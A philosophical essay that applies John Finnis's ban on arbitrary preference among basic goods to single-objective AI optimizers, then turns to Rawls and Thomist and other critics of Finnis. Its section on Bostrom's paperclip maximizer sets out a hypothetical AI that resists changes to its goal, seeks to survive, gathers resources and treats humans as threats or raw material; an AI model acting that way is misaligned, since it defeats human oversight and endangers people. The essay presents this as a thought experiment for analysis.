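# Finnis's ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods, applied to single-objective AI

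## Basic goods and single-objective optimizers

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980, second edition 2011), the legal philosopher John Finnis argues that human flourishing has several basic forms, among them life, knowledge and friendship, and that a reasonable person never treats any of these as worthless or exaggerates one above the others. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a stock example of exaggerating one thing above all others, an imaginary machine that uses up the world in pursuit of a single goal, usually making paperclips. Finnis wrote about people deciding how to live, so using his argument to judge such a machine extends it to a case he was not discussing.

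### New natural law theory

Finnis's school, called new natural law theory, draws on the work of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas held that, for human beings, the natural law consists of the basic principles of practical rationality, by which people can judge an action reasonable or unreasonable. The first of these principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) explains, is that one should do good and avoid evil. This principle gives very little direction by itself, because anyone who acts intelligibly already has some good in view. People have to pursue particular goods, and Aquinas thought they know by inclination that life, procreation, knowledge, society and reasonable conduct are worth pursuing.

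In the 1960s, Germain Grisez published a new interpretation of Aquinas on natural law that challenged the dominant reading. Finnis and Joseph Boyle developed it with him over the following decades. Lyons (2020) summarizes this history in *Of Peacocks, Tulips, And Shotguns*. Finnis says his ethical theory rests on Grisez's version of the classical arguments.

Much of what is new in Finnis's theory is its account of how people come to know the basic goods. Some natural law philosophers described human nature and its powers, then inferred what is good for humans. Finnis thinks no such inference works. Even if every human being wanted to know things, it would not follow that knowledge is good. On his account, people come to see that knowledge is worth having by asking questions and finding answers, and nothing more basic can prove it. Finnis expects readers to find this appeal to self-evidence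 "fishy." He replies that every inquiry relies on principles it cannot prove, most clearly the rules of deductive logic, which any proof of them would have to use. This shows that an unproved starting point need not be arbitrary, but not that play, for example, has the same standing as the rules of logic. Finnis can only invite a reader who doesn't see it to look again, with the words "is a good, in itself, don't you think?" According to Lyons, scholars have disputed almost every foundational part of the theory, and some of the sharpest critics are other followers of Aquinas.

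### The seven basic goods

The 1980 list has seven entries. By "good" Finnis does not yet mean morally good. He means worth wanting for its own sake.

1. Life: every side of the vitality that puts a person in good shape to direct his or her own affairs, including bodily health and freedom from the pain of injury or illness. Finnis considers listing procreation separately and ends up treating it as part of this good.
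2. Knowledge, so long as a person wants it for its own sake.
3. Play: doing something that has no point beyond the doing of it. Finnis remarks that a certain sort of moralist may overlook this one, but that an anthropologist will not.
4. Aesthetic experience: the enjoyment of beauty, in a work that one makes or in something one merely looks at.
5. Sociability, or friendship. In its weakest form this is a minimum of peace between people, and in its strongest it is a friendship in which one person acts for the sake of another's well-being.
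6. Practical reasonableness: bringing one's own intelligence to bear on what to do, how to live and what sort of character to have.
7. Religion, a word Finnis puts in quotation marks. He means a concern with where the order of the universe and human freedom come from, and he thinks it important to have reasoned well about this even if one's answer is agnostic or negative.

Courage and generosity are not on the list because Finnis counts them as ways of pursuing the goods. He also says there is "no magic in the number seven", and his school has since revised the list. Marriage was not on the 1980 list but is on the one in NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, an online study guide, which also combines aesthetic experience with knowledge and expands play to "skilled work and play". Finnis now places play and beauty within knowledge and excellence in performance, according to *Vignettes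 of insight*, an article in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence*. All these revisions keep the claim that matters for a machine with one goal, that there are several basic goods and none can be reduced to another.

Finnis cares more about what makes a good basic than about how many basic goods there are. For him, a good is basic if it is self-evidently good and cannot be reduced to an aspect of another good or a means to one. He also holds that no objective ranking orders the basic goods, a claim known as incommensurability.

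Unlike basic goods, instrumental goods such as money and what Finnis calls "opportunity" are worth having for what they lead to. The same knowledge can be sought as either kind of good. A lawyer may want to know what a statute means because a client is paying for the answer, or may simply want to know. The lawyer treats knowledge as a basic good only in the second case, though the question and the true answer are the same in both. When someone must choose between the two kinds of good, Finnis thinks it reasonable to prefer the basic one, as with life over property.

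Finnis says that people participate in basic goods. Reading a particular book is a project that a reader can finish, but the reader's participation in knowledge has no such end point. In a 1987 paper that Lyons quotes, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis illustrate the distinction with someone who feels ill and goes to the doctor. The patient's purpose is to get better, a definite state of affairs that either comes about or does not. The good is health, which recovery realizes only in part and which remains a reason for many other actions afterwards. People can share in a good during the activity itself, as a scholar shares in knowledge while studying, and no single action, lifetime or culture exhausts it. Finnis reserves the word "commitment" for this open-ended participation, and he calls it irrational to give one's attention only to projects that one can complete by applying set means to a set end.

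The basic goods alone do not settle what anyone should do, since there are more ways to pursue them than anyone has time for. People choose well among these ways through practical reasonableness, which Finnis spells out in nine requirements: a coherent plan of life, no arbitrary preferences among the basic goods, no arbitrary preferences among persons, detachment from one's particular projects, fidelity to one's commitments, efficiency within reason, respect for every basic good in every act, service to the common good of one's communities, and obedience to one's own conscience. For Finnis, morality enters only at this stage, and *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) summarizes its demands as a requirement to deliberate and choose reasonably among the options that the goods make available.

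### What an optimizer does

Efficiency is one of Finnis's nine requirements of practical reasonableness, and he thinks it irrational to make it the supreme one, but the idea of an optimizer starts from efficiency alone.

An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a score. An optimizer is a system that compares the options open to it by the scores they would lead to and takes the highest. Since outcomes are usually uncertain, the figure it compares is normally an average over the possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

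$$a^{*} = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{argmax}} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available options, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that option $a$ leads to outcome $o$, $U$ is the objective function, and $a^{*}$ is the highest-ranked option.

Suppose that $U$ counts only paperclips. One plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain. Another burns down a library and has an even chance of yielding 2,002 paperclips or none. The second plan averages 1,001, one more than the first, so the optimizer chooses it. The library doesn't affect the comparison because $U$ has no term for libraries, and a plan that built a library and averaged 1,001 paperclips would score the same.

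A single-objective optimizer is any system that maximizes one score, however many terms that score has. The score could include one term for libraries and another for human lives. A single-good objective is narrower, because its score depends on only one good.

### The paperclip story

The best-known optimizer in the literature comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, but it could equally have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal.

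Later in the paper he explains how such a machine could come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He then mentions a subtler failure, in which the machine brings about something that people today might judge desirable but that proves to be a false utopia, with "things essential to human flourishing" irreversibly lost. That possibility is closer to Finnis's concerns than the factories are, because the makers of a false utopia could have picked a real good to maximize.

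*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis, which shares its underlying idea with earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, explains why an agent with a goal as small as making paperclips might take up a planet. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with a goal that lies in the future generally has reason to stay in existence, keep that goal from changing, improve its own reasoning and technology, and gather resources.

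The argument about resources is that an agent with mature technology can turn matter and energy to almost any use, such as more computers to think with, backup systems, defences against interference, or paperclips. Expansion also takes little effort once a machine can build probes that copy themselves. It has to design and launch only one successful probe to gain whatever all the copies reach, so even a slight benefit from more territory makes expansion worthwhile.

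A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can spend more resources checking that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent continues, and keeps acquiring the resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected score. In its plans, such an agent treats human beings as possible threats and as physical material.

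Bostrom attaches conditions to these claims. The 32-paperclip agent keeps checking only if using extra resources has no downside that matters to it, so an objective function that penalized their use could end the checking. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot easily acquire resources or convert them into anything useful, or for an agent whose rivals expanded first. Even where the thesis applies, it supports predictions about what a powerful agent would pursue, but few about the particular steps it would take.

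Survival and knowledge are among these convergent aims, and both have counterparts among Finnis's basic goods, which are worth pursuing for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer, however, has reason to keep itself running and learn a good deal of physics only while doing so leads to paperclips. Bostrom observes that an agent might not value knowledge and understanding for their own sake, and might even prefer less of them if acquiring them took too many resources. For such an agent, they are what Finnis would call instrumental goods. The paperclip count resembles a basic good in that it can never be completed, but this is only because another paperclip can always be added, and participating in knowledge is not a matter of adding to a count.

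The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment, so it does not describe any present system or show how present systems behave. According to the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a machine with that goal, and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Bostrom called his 2003 paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and he set aside machines that are clever in only one domain, such as the chess computer Deep Blue.

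The most obvious objection to the imaginary machine is that it would leave nobody alive. Most moral theories can condemn that without a list of basic goods, so does the second requirement, which forbids arbitrary preferences among those goods, explain what is wrong with the machine or only add another reason to condemn it? Deep Blue, which only played chess, raises a different question, which is whether a system built for one kind of task also breaks the requirement. If narrowness were enough to break it, a great deal of ordinary software would do so, and so would a scholar who devotes a whole life to one subject.

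## What the requirement forbids and what it allows

A scholar can give a whole life to one subject without breaking the second requirement. Finnis thinks that in the abstract nobody has a reason to leave out any basic good. But life is short, and each choice of commitments and projects rules out others that would have been just as reasonable.

Finnis admits that these choices involve losses. Someone who commits to scholarship fails to save the lives they might have saved as a doctor, and has fewer chances to serve the community through politics, art or preaching. Even within scholarship, research into one question leaves other questions unanswered. Every human choice has such losses as side effects, and he thinks it is often reasonable to disregard all of them.

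### The four faults

Finnis's requirement rules out "leaving out of account, or arbitrary discounting or exaggeration" of any basic human value. ("Value" was his word for a basic good in 1980, a choice he soon regretted.) *Fundamentals of Ethics* (1983), as Lyons quotes it, restates the requirement as an instruction that names the same three faults.

In the original sentence, Finnis applies "arbitrary" to discounting and exaggerating but not to leaving out. This may be an accident of style, but it fits the rest of his view. People can have good reasons for giving one good less attention than another, so he forbids only arbitrary discounting. But he sees no good reason to treat a basic good as if it were not a good. The scholar may therefore ignore the particular patients a doctor would have saved, but may not ignore life as a good.

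Finnis gives examples a few pages later, while discussing fairness between persons. Being fair to everyone does not entitle anybody to be indifferent to disease and death, to prefer trash to art, to favour the comforts of ignorance, or to repress all play as beneath human dignity. He also objects to treating religion, the search for the ultimate source of things, as an instrument of statecraft. A ruler who encourages religion because believers are easier to govern still promotes a basic good, but wrongly values it only as a means.

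The fourth fault is to base a plan of life on overvaluing things that are not basic goods, which makes the plan unreasonable however the person compares the basic goods with one another. Wealth and "opportunity", which Finnis explains in a note as power, are instrumental goods. Reputation and pleasure are secondary goods. A good reputation is worth having as a sign of real achievement. Pleasure is part of sharing fully in a basic good. People enjoy finding things out and enjoy their friends' company, but what they want is to find something out or to have the friend. Finnis thinks that sharing in a good without enjoying it is still worthwhile, as far as it goes. In his 2011 postscript, he calls pleasure important and delightful but denies that it is an intelligible good in itself.

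In *The Other Basic Values*, the chapter that lists the goods, Finnis suggests how people come to make such mistakes. The pursuit of a good such as truth, or of a material means such as food, can become locked into "a pattern of exclusiveness". He offers this to explain selfishness, in which people stop caring whether anyone else has what they are pursuing. It would also explain why someone keeps accumulating money long after forgetting what it was for.

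Mark Murphy, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with Finnis among contemporary writers in Aquinas's tradition, has a similar principle in his 2001 theory, which forbids dismissing or devaluing aspects of well-being. Dismissing a good is close to leaving it out of account, and devaluing it is close to discounting it. Murphy's label does not mention exaggeration and may not need to, because anyone who exaggerates the importance of one good, such as knowledge, undervalues the others relative to it. But Finnis's mention of exaggeration is still useful, because many people who exaggerate one good never think about the others and don't realize they are undervaluing them.

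### Concentration and devaluation

Finnis expects any coherent plan of life to concentrate to some degree on one or a few basic goods at the expense of the rest, possibly permanently. He considers the plan reasonable if it rests on the person's assessment of his or her capacities, circumstances and even tastes, but unreasonable if it rests on devaluing any basic good.

Finnis gives the example of a scholar who has little taste or capacity for friendship and feels that life would have no savour without the pursuit of knowledge. The scholar may continue to live this way, but may not deny that friendship is good in itself, or that human life is good apart from any truth-seeking in it. Finnis accepts that someone may have no taste for a basic good, but calls it "stupid or arbitrary" to think, speak or act as if it were not a real form of good.

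The hours a person spends on each good don't show whether that person breaks the requirement. Two scholars might both spend every evening in the library and never have dinner with friends. One is shy, works slowly and has an unusual gift for ancient languages, and doesn't break the requirement. The other does, by despising friendship as a distraction for people with nothing to find out.

Finnis can let taste justify so much because he thinks each person's order of priorities is a fact about that person. The reasons for it properly concern temperament, upbringing, capacities and opportunities, not any difference in worth between the goods. Whether there could be such a difference is a separate dispute. A scholar might give up a career to nurse a sick spouse, or risk death to pull a stranger out of a river. In Finnis's view, the scholar has changed plans without knowledge becoming less valuable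 or life more so.

Acting as if friendship were worthless is harder to recognize than saying so. On an ordinary day the shy scholar and the contemptuous one do the same things, and Finnis gives no rule for telling them apart. Presumably the difference would show when someone else's friendships were affected. If a student asked for a week off to look after a friend, for instance, the contemptuous scholar would see nothing to weigh against the missed work.

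In his 2011 postscript, Finnis concedes that his original chapter never identified what unites the nine requirements, and he derives them all from the principle that all of a person's choices should be open to the flourishing of all human persons and groups. A person can be open to a good without working for it. The shy scholar, for example, can have no friends, be glad that other people have them, and do nothing to spoil those friendships.

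In the postscript, Finnis also corrects the first edition's description of failures to meet the requirements as irrational. He now calls them "not so much irrational as unreasonable, and wrong". The new wording better fits the contemptuous scholar, who may reason flawlessly about manuscripts and how best to spend a research grant.

### Rulers, parents and other people's lives

Meeting the requirement takes more than admitting that friendship is good. Finnis describes someone who treats truth, friendship, play or another basic good "as of no account" and never asks whether their plans make "reasonable allowance" for taking part in it. He says one can properly accuse such a person of irrationality and of "stunting or mutilating" both themselves and anyone in their care.

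Finnis has statesmen and parents in mind, though he extends the accusation to anyone who directs their own life. It applies most strongly to people with power over others, because those others have to live under their plans. A scholar with no taste for games can skip them, but when a father with the same lack of interest decides whether his children will play, his tastes are not among their capacities or circumstances.

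Reasonable allowance is a loose standard, since Finnis doesn't require equal shares or set a minimum. The accusation describes a person who both treats a good as of no account and never asks the question. He does not say what to think of a mother who asks it often and gets the answer wrong. He also limits what people in charge may do in the name of a good. He thinks it is "quite unreasonable" for scholarly rulers or parents to impose their own chosen standards of excellence on every subject or child, and even more unreasonable to deny that knowledge is a form of excellence. So a learned king must not force his subjects to study or encourage them to stay ignorant.

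Lyons reads the passage more strictly, concluding that any full human life should be devoted in some part, "as much as possible", to each of the basic goods. Finnis's section doesn't say this, and it is hard to reconcile with the permission to concentrate on some goods at the permanent expense of others, which Lyons himself reports a few lines earlier. A life can't permanently forgo a good and also devote some part to it, unless "as much as possible" can mean not at all.

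### Four lives

Finnis never sets the requirement out as a procedure, but his text contains the questions for one, and they have a natural order:

1. What is the plan of life finally for? If the answer is money, power, reputation or pleasure, with nothing beyond them, the person overvalues something that is not a basic good.
2. If the plan centres on a basic good, why that one? Capacities, circumstances and tastes are acceptable answers. A low opinion of the other goods is not.
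3. Does the person think, speak or act as if some other basic good were not really good, whether for himself or herself or for other people?
4. Has the person asked whether the plan makes reasonable allowance for the other goods, including in the lives of people in his or her care, and does it?

The scholar with little taste for friendship meets the requirement, because he or she chose a plan centred on knowledge for reasons of temperament and talent and accepts that friendship is good. For a scholar who lives alone, reasonable allowance for friendship might mean very little, perhaps a readiness to put the books down when a neighbour falls ill. A scholar with small children owes much more, since children who never play and have no friends are missing goods they did not choose to give up. A scholar with plenty of friends can still fail the requirement if he or she keeps up with colleagues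 only because they write useful references, and so treats friendship as merely instrumental.

Lyons writes that it would be unreasonable to become a physician for the sake of money and reputation and not out of commitment to the good of life. Such a physician may treat patients just as well as a colleague who cares about health, and may readily agree that life, friendship and knowledge are all good. The fault is in the career's purpose. Finnis names the practice of medicine "for the sake of human life" as a model of a reasonable commitment, and this physician does the same daily work without that purpose.

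"Only for money" needs some care, because money is always a means to something. A physician who dislikes the job but does it to feed a family is working for the family's lives and for the people in it. Finnis objects to overvaluing wealth, not to earning wages. A physician fails the requirement if he has no purpose beyond the money, or would give up health, friends and honest judgment to get more of it. When Finnis discusses coherent plans of life, he cites the parable in Luke's gospel of a man who put all his energy into gathering riches, meaning only to eat and drink them up, and then learned that he would die that night.

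A parent who forbids all play because they think play is beneath human dignity is the easiest of the four to judge. Finnis gives this as an example of setting the second requirement aside, and because the parent imposes the ban on a child, the charge of stunting someone in one's care applies as well. Other reasons are harder to judge. A family fleeing a war may have no time for games, and its plan rests on circumstances. A parent who bans games for a month before an examination is concentrating on knowledge for a while. But if the month becomes a whole childhood, and the parent says throughout that play is a fine thing which other children are lucky to have, the parent has said nothing false about play yet has acted as if it were of no account, making no allowance for it in the one life where the decision mattered. Finnis's phrase "think or speak or act" covers this case, which a test of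 stated beliefs alone would miss.

A contemplative monk gives up more than the scholar does. He will never marry, may rarely see his family, and spends much of the day in silence. But religion is on Finnis's list, and a monk may choose it as a scholar chooses knowledge, because the life suits him and he has the chance to live it. He also takes part in other goods, since he reads, works with his hands and lives in a community. The only good he takes no part in is marriage, a later addition to the list. Lyons's formula would therefore count against every celibate, while Finnis's wording allows a person to forgo marriage for reasons like the monk's.

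The monk could fail the requirement because of what he believes about other people's lives. He might hold that human beings exist simply for the glory of God, and conclude that people who spend their lives on music or raising children are wasting them. Finnis responds by asking whether God's glory might appear in any of the many aspects of human flourishing, and whether love of God might take the form of any of the countless reasonable lives. A monk who answers no has devalued most of the basic goods, while one who answers yes can keep his vows and still admire the musician.

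### Attachment to a single project

Suppose a lexicographer has spent thirty years on a dictionary. She took up the work because it suited her, and she thinks friendship and play are good and makes time for both. But if the dictionary failed, she would consider her whole life meaningless. She meets the second requirement but breaks the fourth, which Finnis calls detachment. In his account, fanatics break it by giving a particular project the "overriding and unconditional significance" that only a basic good and a general commitment can have. Knowledge, the good that the dictionary serves, would still be worth pursuing if the dictionary failed.

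Detachment does not justify giving up easily, because the fifth requirement, fidelity, forbids people to abandon their general commitments lightly. It also requires them to keep looking for new and better ways to carry out those commitments. Finnis presents fidelity as the balance between fanaticism and dropping out. Murphy likewise has a separate principle against flightiness and stubbornness.

Detachment and the second requirement overlap. Finnis says the lexicographer's attitude is wrong because it "devalues" a basic good, reasonable self-determination, in which people take part just by trying to do something sensible and worthwhile, whether or not it works out. On that description, she is guilty of a kind of devaluation after all. The overlap would not trouble Finnis, since he says that all the requirements are interrelated and can be regarded as aspects of one another. He also uses the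 word "fanatic" for people who are mistaken about the goods themselves, not only in connection with projects. In his argument against maximizing the good, he writes that only an "inhumane fanatic" believes human beings flourish in only one way or for only one purpose.

The two are still worth distinguishing because they call for different corrections. Someone who despises friendship needs to see that it is good, but the lexicographer already sees this, so arguing about what belongs on the list of goods would not help her.

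### The dispute with Rawls

In the same section, Finnis uses the requirement to criticise John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree on in an imagined "Original Position", where a "veil of ignorance" hides from them who they will be in the society they are designing. They still need some idea of what is worth having, so Rawls gives them a "thin theory of the good", which contains liberty, opportunity, wealth and self-respect. He calls these primary goods and argues that it is rational to want them whatever else one wants, since people generally need them to form and carry out any plan of life. People in the Original Position are not allowed to attribute intrinsic value to truth, play, art or friendship.

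Two of Rawls's four primary goods, wealth and opportunity, are Finnis's own examples of instrumental goods, and Rawls's list omits most of what Finnis counts as basic. Finnis calls the result a "radical emaciation of human good". He says the theory is arbitrary and that no satisfactory reason for it is available.

Finnis's notes record that Rawls wanted to keep comparisons of the intrinsic value of different activities out of only one decision, the choice of basic principles of justice, for the sake of what he called democracy in judging one another's excellences. Rawls granted that people can obviously make such comparisons. He never claimed that excellence is a matter of taste, or that people's standards for judging it lack a rational basis in everyday life. But principles of justice bind everyone, including people whose lives centre on different things. If the principles assumed that a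 scholar's life was better than a card player's, the card player would have to live under terms that treated his life as worth less. Both of them need liberty and an income, so both can accept terms based on those needs.

Rawls does fairly well by the test for the four lives. He sets friendship aside for one purpose and says why, but he does not think it is worthless or advise anyone to live as if it were. The disagreement is over whether leaving out a good for a limited purpose, with a stated reason, is a way of acting as if it were not good. The same question arises for software with a narrow job.

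Finnis accepts that the Original Position is of some use for testing fairness between persons, which is his third requirement. If the parties would all agree on a principle without knowing who they were, the principle favours nobody. But he argues that a principle they would reject is not necessarily unfair, because they have to choose without using something that people in the real world know, that knowledge is better than ignorance. They might therefore reject a law that funded schools because ignorance is bad for children, even if the law treated every child alike. If knowledge is good for everybody, favouring it does not favour one person over another.

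Finnis also objects, mainly to utilitarians, that a scheme which starts by giving every desire an equal claim has to count the wish to keep other people ignorant alongside the wish to learn. He sees no reason to give the two equal standing, even provisionally. In a note, he says that a muted form of the utilitarian view also lies at the root of Rawls's book.

The argument works best for knowledge, which hardly anyone thinks is worse than ignorance. It is less convincing for another of Finnis's examples, the preference for art over trash, and for religion, where people who disagree often think they are disagreeing about what is really good, not about tastes. Finnis needs to distinguish the basic goods from matters of taste and ability, and Rawls was concerned with what happens when citizens draw that distinction differently. In practice their positions are closer than their language suggests,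 since neither would let rulers force their own standards of excellence on everyone. They still disagree about whether lawmakers may give "knowledge is good" as a reason for a law.

Finnis claims that no satisfactory reason is available, which is more than his argument shows. One reason for the thin theory is the wish for terms that people with very different plans can all accept, even if that reason is not good enough. "Arbitrary" therefore has to mean lacking an adequate reason, not lacking any reason. Someone who ranks one basic good above the others could then answer the charge of arbitrariness by giving an adequate reason, so Finnis has to show that there isn't one.

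## Why preferring one good counts as arbitrary

Finnis allows a scholar to put knowledge first in their own life for reasons of talent and temperament. Those reasons cannot show that knowledge is better than friendship for everyone, because other people have different talents and temperaments. A general ranking would have to be based on the goods themselves, and Finnis argues that nothing about them supports one.

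### The argument in steps

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis gives three reasons for denying that the basic goods form an objective hierarchy. The goods are equally self-evident and equally irreducible, the two features that make a good basic, and each "can reasonably be regarded as the most important" when a person concentrates on it. McInerny (1980) quotes these reasons in *The Principles of Natural Law* before disputing the conclusion.

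The last ground is the common experience that different goods seem most important at different times. A woman who has just escaped drowning may feel that nothing matters more than being alive, and a year later, at a friend's funeral, that nothing matters more than friendship. She may have been right both times. But each good could seem most important in turn even if one of them really was, so Finnis needs a further reason to think that the goods cannot be ranked.

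Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) argue in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* that nobody can meaningfully call one basic good, considered just as such, better than another. A basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason behind it. If someone could measure knowledge against friendship, either the two would be the same kind of good, or both would reduce to something more fundamental that served as the measure, and so neither would be basic. Pleasure, for example, could be that measure if knowledge and friendship were good only because people enjoy them. Since the goods are both diverse and basic, they have no common measure.

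This argument is about categories of good. The same paper makes a separate claim about particular options, and its authors admit that they had sometimes confused the two. For example, someone choosing between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday may want the same goods from both, but each holiday still has some appeal that the other lacks. Koons, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, quotes Robert George, another member of the school, who combines the two claims by saying that basic values and their instances in people's options "cannot be weighed and measured in accordance with an objective standard of comparison".

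Finnis (1990), in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, adds an argument from free choice. If one option came out best on a single scale, the reasons for the others would lose their appeal, leaving nothing to choose between. Yet people deciding whether to go to a lecture, read a good book, see a film or talk to friends find that every option keeps its appeal, and only choosing settles the matter. Finnis compares looking for the best answer in a hard legal case to looking for the novel that is both the most romantic and the shortest. In notes added later, he qualifies the argument by allowing that one option can sometimes dominate the rest, and that people can act against the better reason from a motive such as fear.

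The charge of arbitrariness then follows in five steps:

1. There are several basic goods, and none of them reduces to another or to anything more basic.
2. Ranking one good above another for everybody would take a measure that applies to both.
3. Such a measure would have to be more basic than the goods, so there isn't one.
4. A general ranking that lowers one of the goods therefore has no reason behind it in the goods themselves.
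5. A person's own circumstances can justify priorities only for that person, so nothing supports the general ranking except feeling or habit.

Finnis also describes how someone could sincerely come to believe in an unsupported ranking. After people choose, the reasons for their choice usually seem to outweigh the reasons for the alternatives. Thirty years after choosing scholarship, a scholar may think knowledge plainly matters more than friendship and not realize that the choice made it seem so.

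### Equally basic, but not equal in worth

Chappell (2020), in *On not saying more than we know*, finds the school unclear on whether "no hierarchy" means that all the basic goods are worth the same. In standard economic theory, two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. She thinks Finnis cannot mean this, because he thinks the basic goods are all equally goods. She also thinks he cannot mean that people may never trade one good for another, since "everyone sane allows some trade-offs" and the only dispute is over which ones.

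The economists' sense fits the 1987 paper better than Chappell allows. Finnis holds that the basic goods are equally fundamental, in that they are equally underived and equally self-evident. This does not imply that they have equal amounts of worth. Grisez and colleagues write that the purposes people pursue for the sake of basic goods are alike only in that people desire each for some reason.

Practical choices also give us a reason not to read the claim as one about equal worth. If two options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. Suppose a scholar cannot decide between a fellowship abroad and staying near her friends. If the fellowship then offers to pay for one more book, she will probably still be undecided, and that isn't irrational. This suggests that her options were not equal to begin with, though it doesn't show that options are never equal.

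### The Thomist case for a hierarchy

Many followers of Aquinas reject step 4 and think the goods do have an order. Aquinas arranged natural inclinations by how widely other beings share them. All creatures are inclined to preserve themselves, animals are also inclined to have and raise offspring, and humans, as rational beings, are also inclined to know the truth. McInerny reasons that because humans are rational agents, their end is the good or perfection of rational activity. He reports that Aristotle and Aquinas, who regarded contemplation as that perfection, both ranked it objectively highest.

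Finnis knowingly departs from Aquinas here. He calls the threefold order an "irrelevant schematization" in ethics, because it brings theoretical questions about human nature into a discussion of what is worth pursuing. He denies that facts about human nature can prove what is good, so he has the same reason to reject the argument that truth is better than health because only humans seek truth.

McInerny has a stronger point about the purpose of denying a hierarchy, which he takes to be protecting every basic good from direct attack. He replies that a hierarchy would remove this protection only if it reduced the lower goods to mere instruments. His own hierarchy doesn't do this, since a good can be an end in itself and still serve a higher one. Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas thought that anyone could live on contemplation alone. McInerny also sees no conflict between an objective hierarchy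 and people's different personal priorities. These arguments make a hierarchy look less dangerous than Finnis supposes, but they do less to show that one exists, since much of McInerny's case is that Aquinas believed in it.

Coyle (2017), in *Natural Law and Goodness in Thomistic Ethics*, defends a stricter ranking of goods. He reads Aquinas as holding that virtuous goods such as friendship, charity and justice are the fundamental human goods. On this reading, health and knowledge, which Finnis counts as basic, are natural goods of lower rank, and Aquinas saw such goods as "necessary instruments in the service of happiness". Coyle accuses Finnis of reversing this ranking by treating the virtues as ways of pursuing health, knowledge and the other basic goods.

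Coyle and McInerny also disagree about what belongs near the top of the ranking. McInerny describes the moral virtues as preparing a person for contemplation, while Coyle says that happiness in this life consists mainly in acts of virtue. Their disagreement makes it harder to claim that the correct ranking is obvious to anyone who thinks clearly, though it doesn't refute either of them.

Grisez and colleagues deny that God's goodness is the ultimate reason for human action, so even for a Christian, the fact that nothing could be better than God does not settle the question. They accept that people who see God as the source of all goodness can regard every human fulfilment as a share in God's goodness. But people act to bring about human fulfilment, and no human action can bring about an instance of God's own goodness. People can seek harmony with God through action, but that harmony is a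 human good, alongside life and knowledge.

They still give religion an unusual role. For someone who sees right and wrong as directions from God, every choice between them affects harmony with God, so the purpose of avoiding sin can guide a whole life in a way that no career can. They also think that some priorities hold for everyone before any choice of a life plan, such as following conscience when it conflicts with what one wants and bringing one's feelings into line with reasonable choices.

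They call this an order without a hierarchy, because it comes from being fully reasonable about all the goods together, and no single good prevails in every right choice. Their example is a girl hurrying to a playground who stops to help a confused old man in a busy street. She acts well, and she does so for the sake of his safety, without thinking about duty or conscience.

### Koons on what the goods can and cannot rank

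Koons accepts that no single substance, such as pleasure, underlies all value, but he objects to how much Finnis's school infers from this. He accepts what he calls limited comparability, the modest claim that some pairs of options have no ranking. He thinks the school holds what he calls unlimited incomparability, the claim that no two distinct forms of good ever rank by their intrinsic worth.

Several of the school's arguments support only the modest claim. Koons replies that if free choice requires options that reason does not rank, there must be some such options, but reason could still rank many others. People may also be free partly because they don't know which option is better. Koons also considers an argument of his own, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining several voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of plausible conditions. If we treat each good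 as a voter, the theorem might seem to rule out an overall ranking of options. Koons answers that one can reject some of the conditions, and that even if they all held, the theorem would rule out only a complete ranking.

Koons challenges step 2 by arguing that ranking does not require measuring. A judge can put one singer ahead of another without being able to say by how much. Koons also thinks that different kinds of good can be ranked by analogy, even if they have no common ingredient. Following Aristotle, he holds that sight is to the body as intelligence is to the soul, so if the soul is higher than the body, intelligence is better than sight. If that works, the 1987 argument missed the possibility of ranking two goods that are neither the same kind of thing nor reducible to something more basic. But this ranking depends on ranking the soul above the body, and Finnis would ask why that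 ranking, too, should guide anyone's choices.

Koons also distinguishes abstract comparisons, which are between goods as such, like knowledge and friendship, from concrete comparisons, which are between the options in an actual situation, like reading this book tonight and visiting this friend. Koons says that one good is strongly preferable to another in the abstract if the option with more of it is better in every choice where the options differ in value only in how much of those two goods they contain. If no concrete options are ever comparable across different goods, then no goods are comparable in the abstract. The reverse does not follow, because knowledge and friendship might have no general ranking even though saving a friendship tonight is clearly better than reading one more page.

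Koons complains that the school seldom draws attention to this distinction and that many of its arguments support only the abstract claim. The 1987 paper does distinguish similarly between categories of good and their instances. The complaint matters less for the second requirement than for other parts of Finnis's theory. As Koons observes, the school needs concrete incomparability to defend free will and to argue against moral theories that require people to produce the most good overall. The abstract claim is enough for the second requirement, which forbids thinking or acting as if a whole form of good were worthless or inferior.

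Many of the most persuasive examples against Finnis therefore don't challenge the second requirement. Koons says that any rational and uncorrupted person would see that saving a young child's life is worth more than a trivial bit of play. Finnis would agree that we should save the child, but he could explain this through fairness, since nobody would want a stranger to finish a card game while their own child drowned. Even if Koons's explanation is better, his example compares a life with a trivial instance of play, so it doesn't show that play as such ranks below life.

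Harmony with God is a more serious counterexample because it is abstract. Koons thinks the value of harmony with God's will and of honouring God's name is strongly preferable to every other value. If he is right, at least one good outranks the rest.

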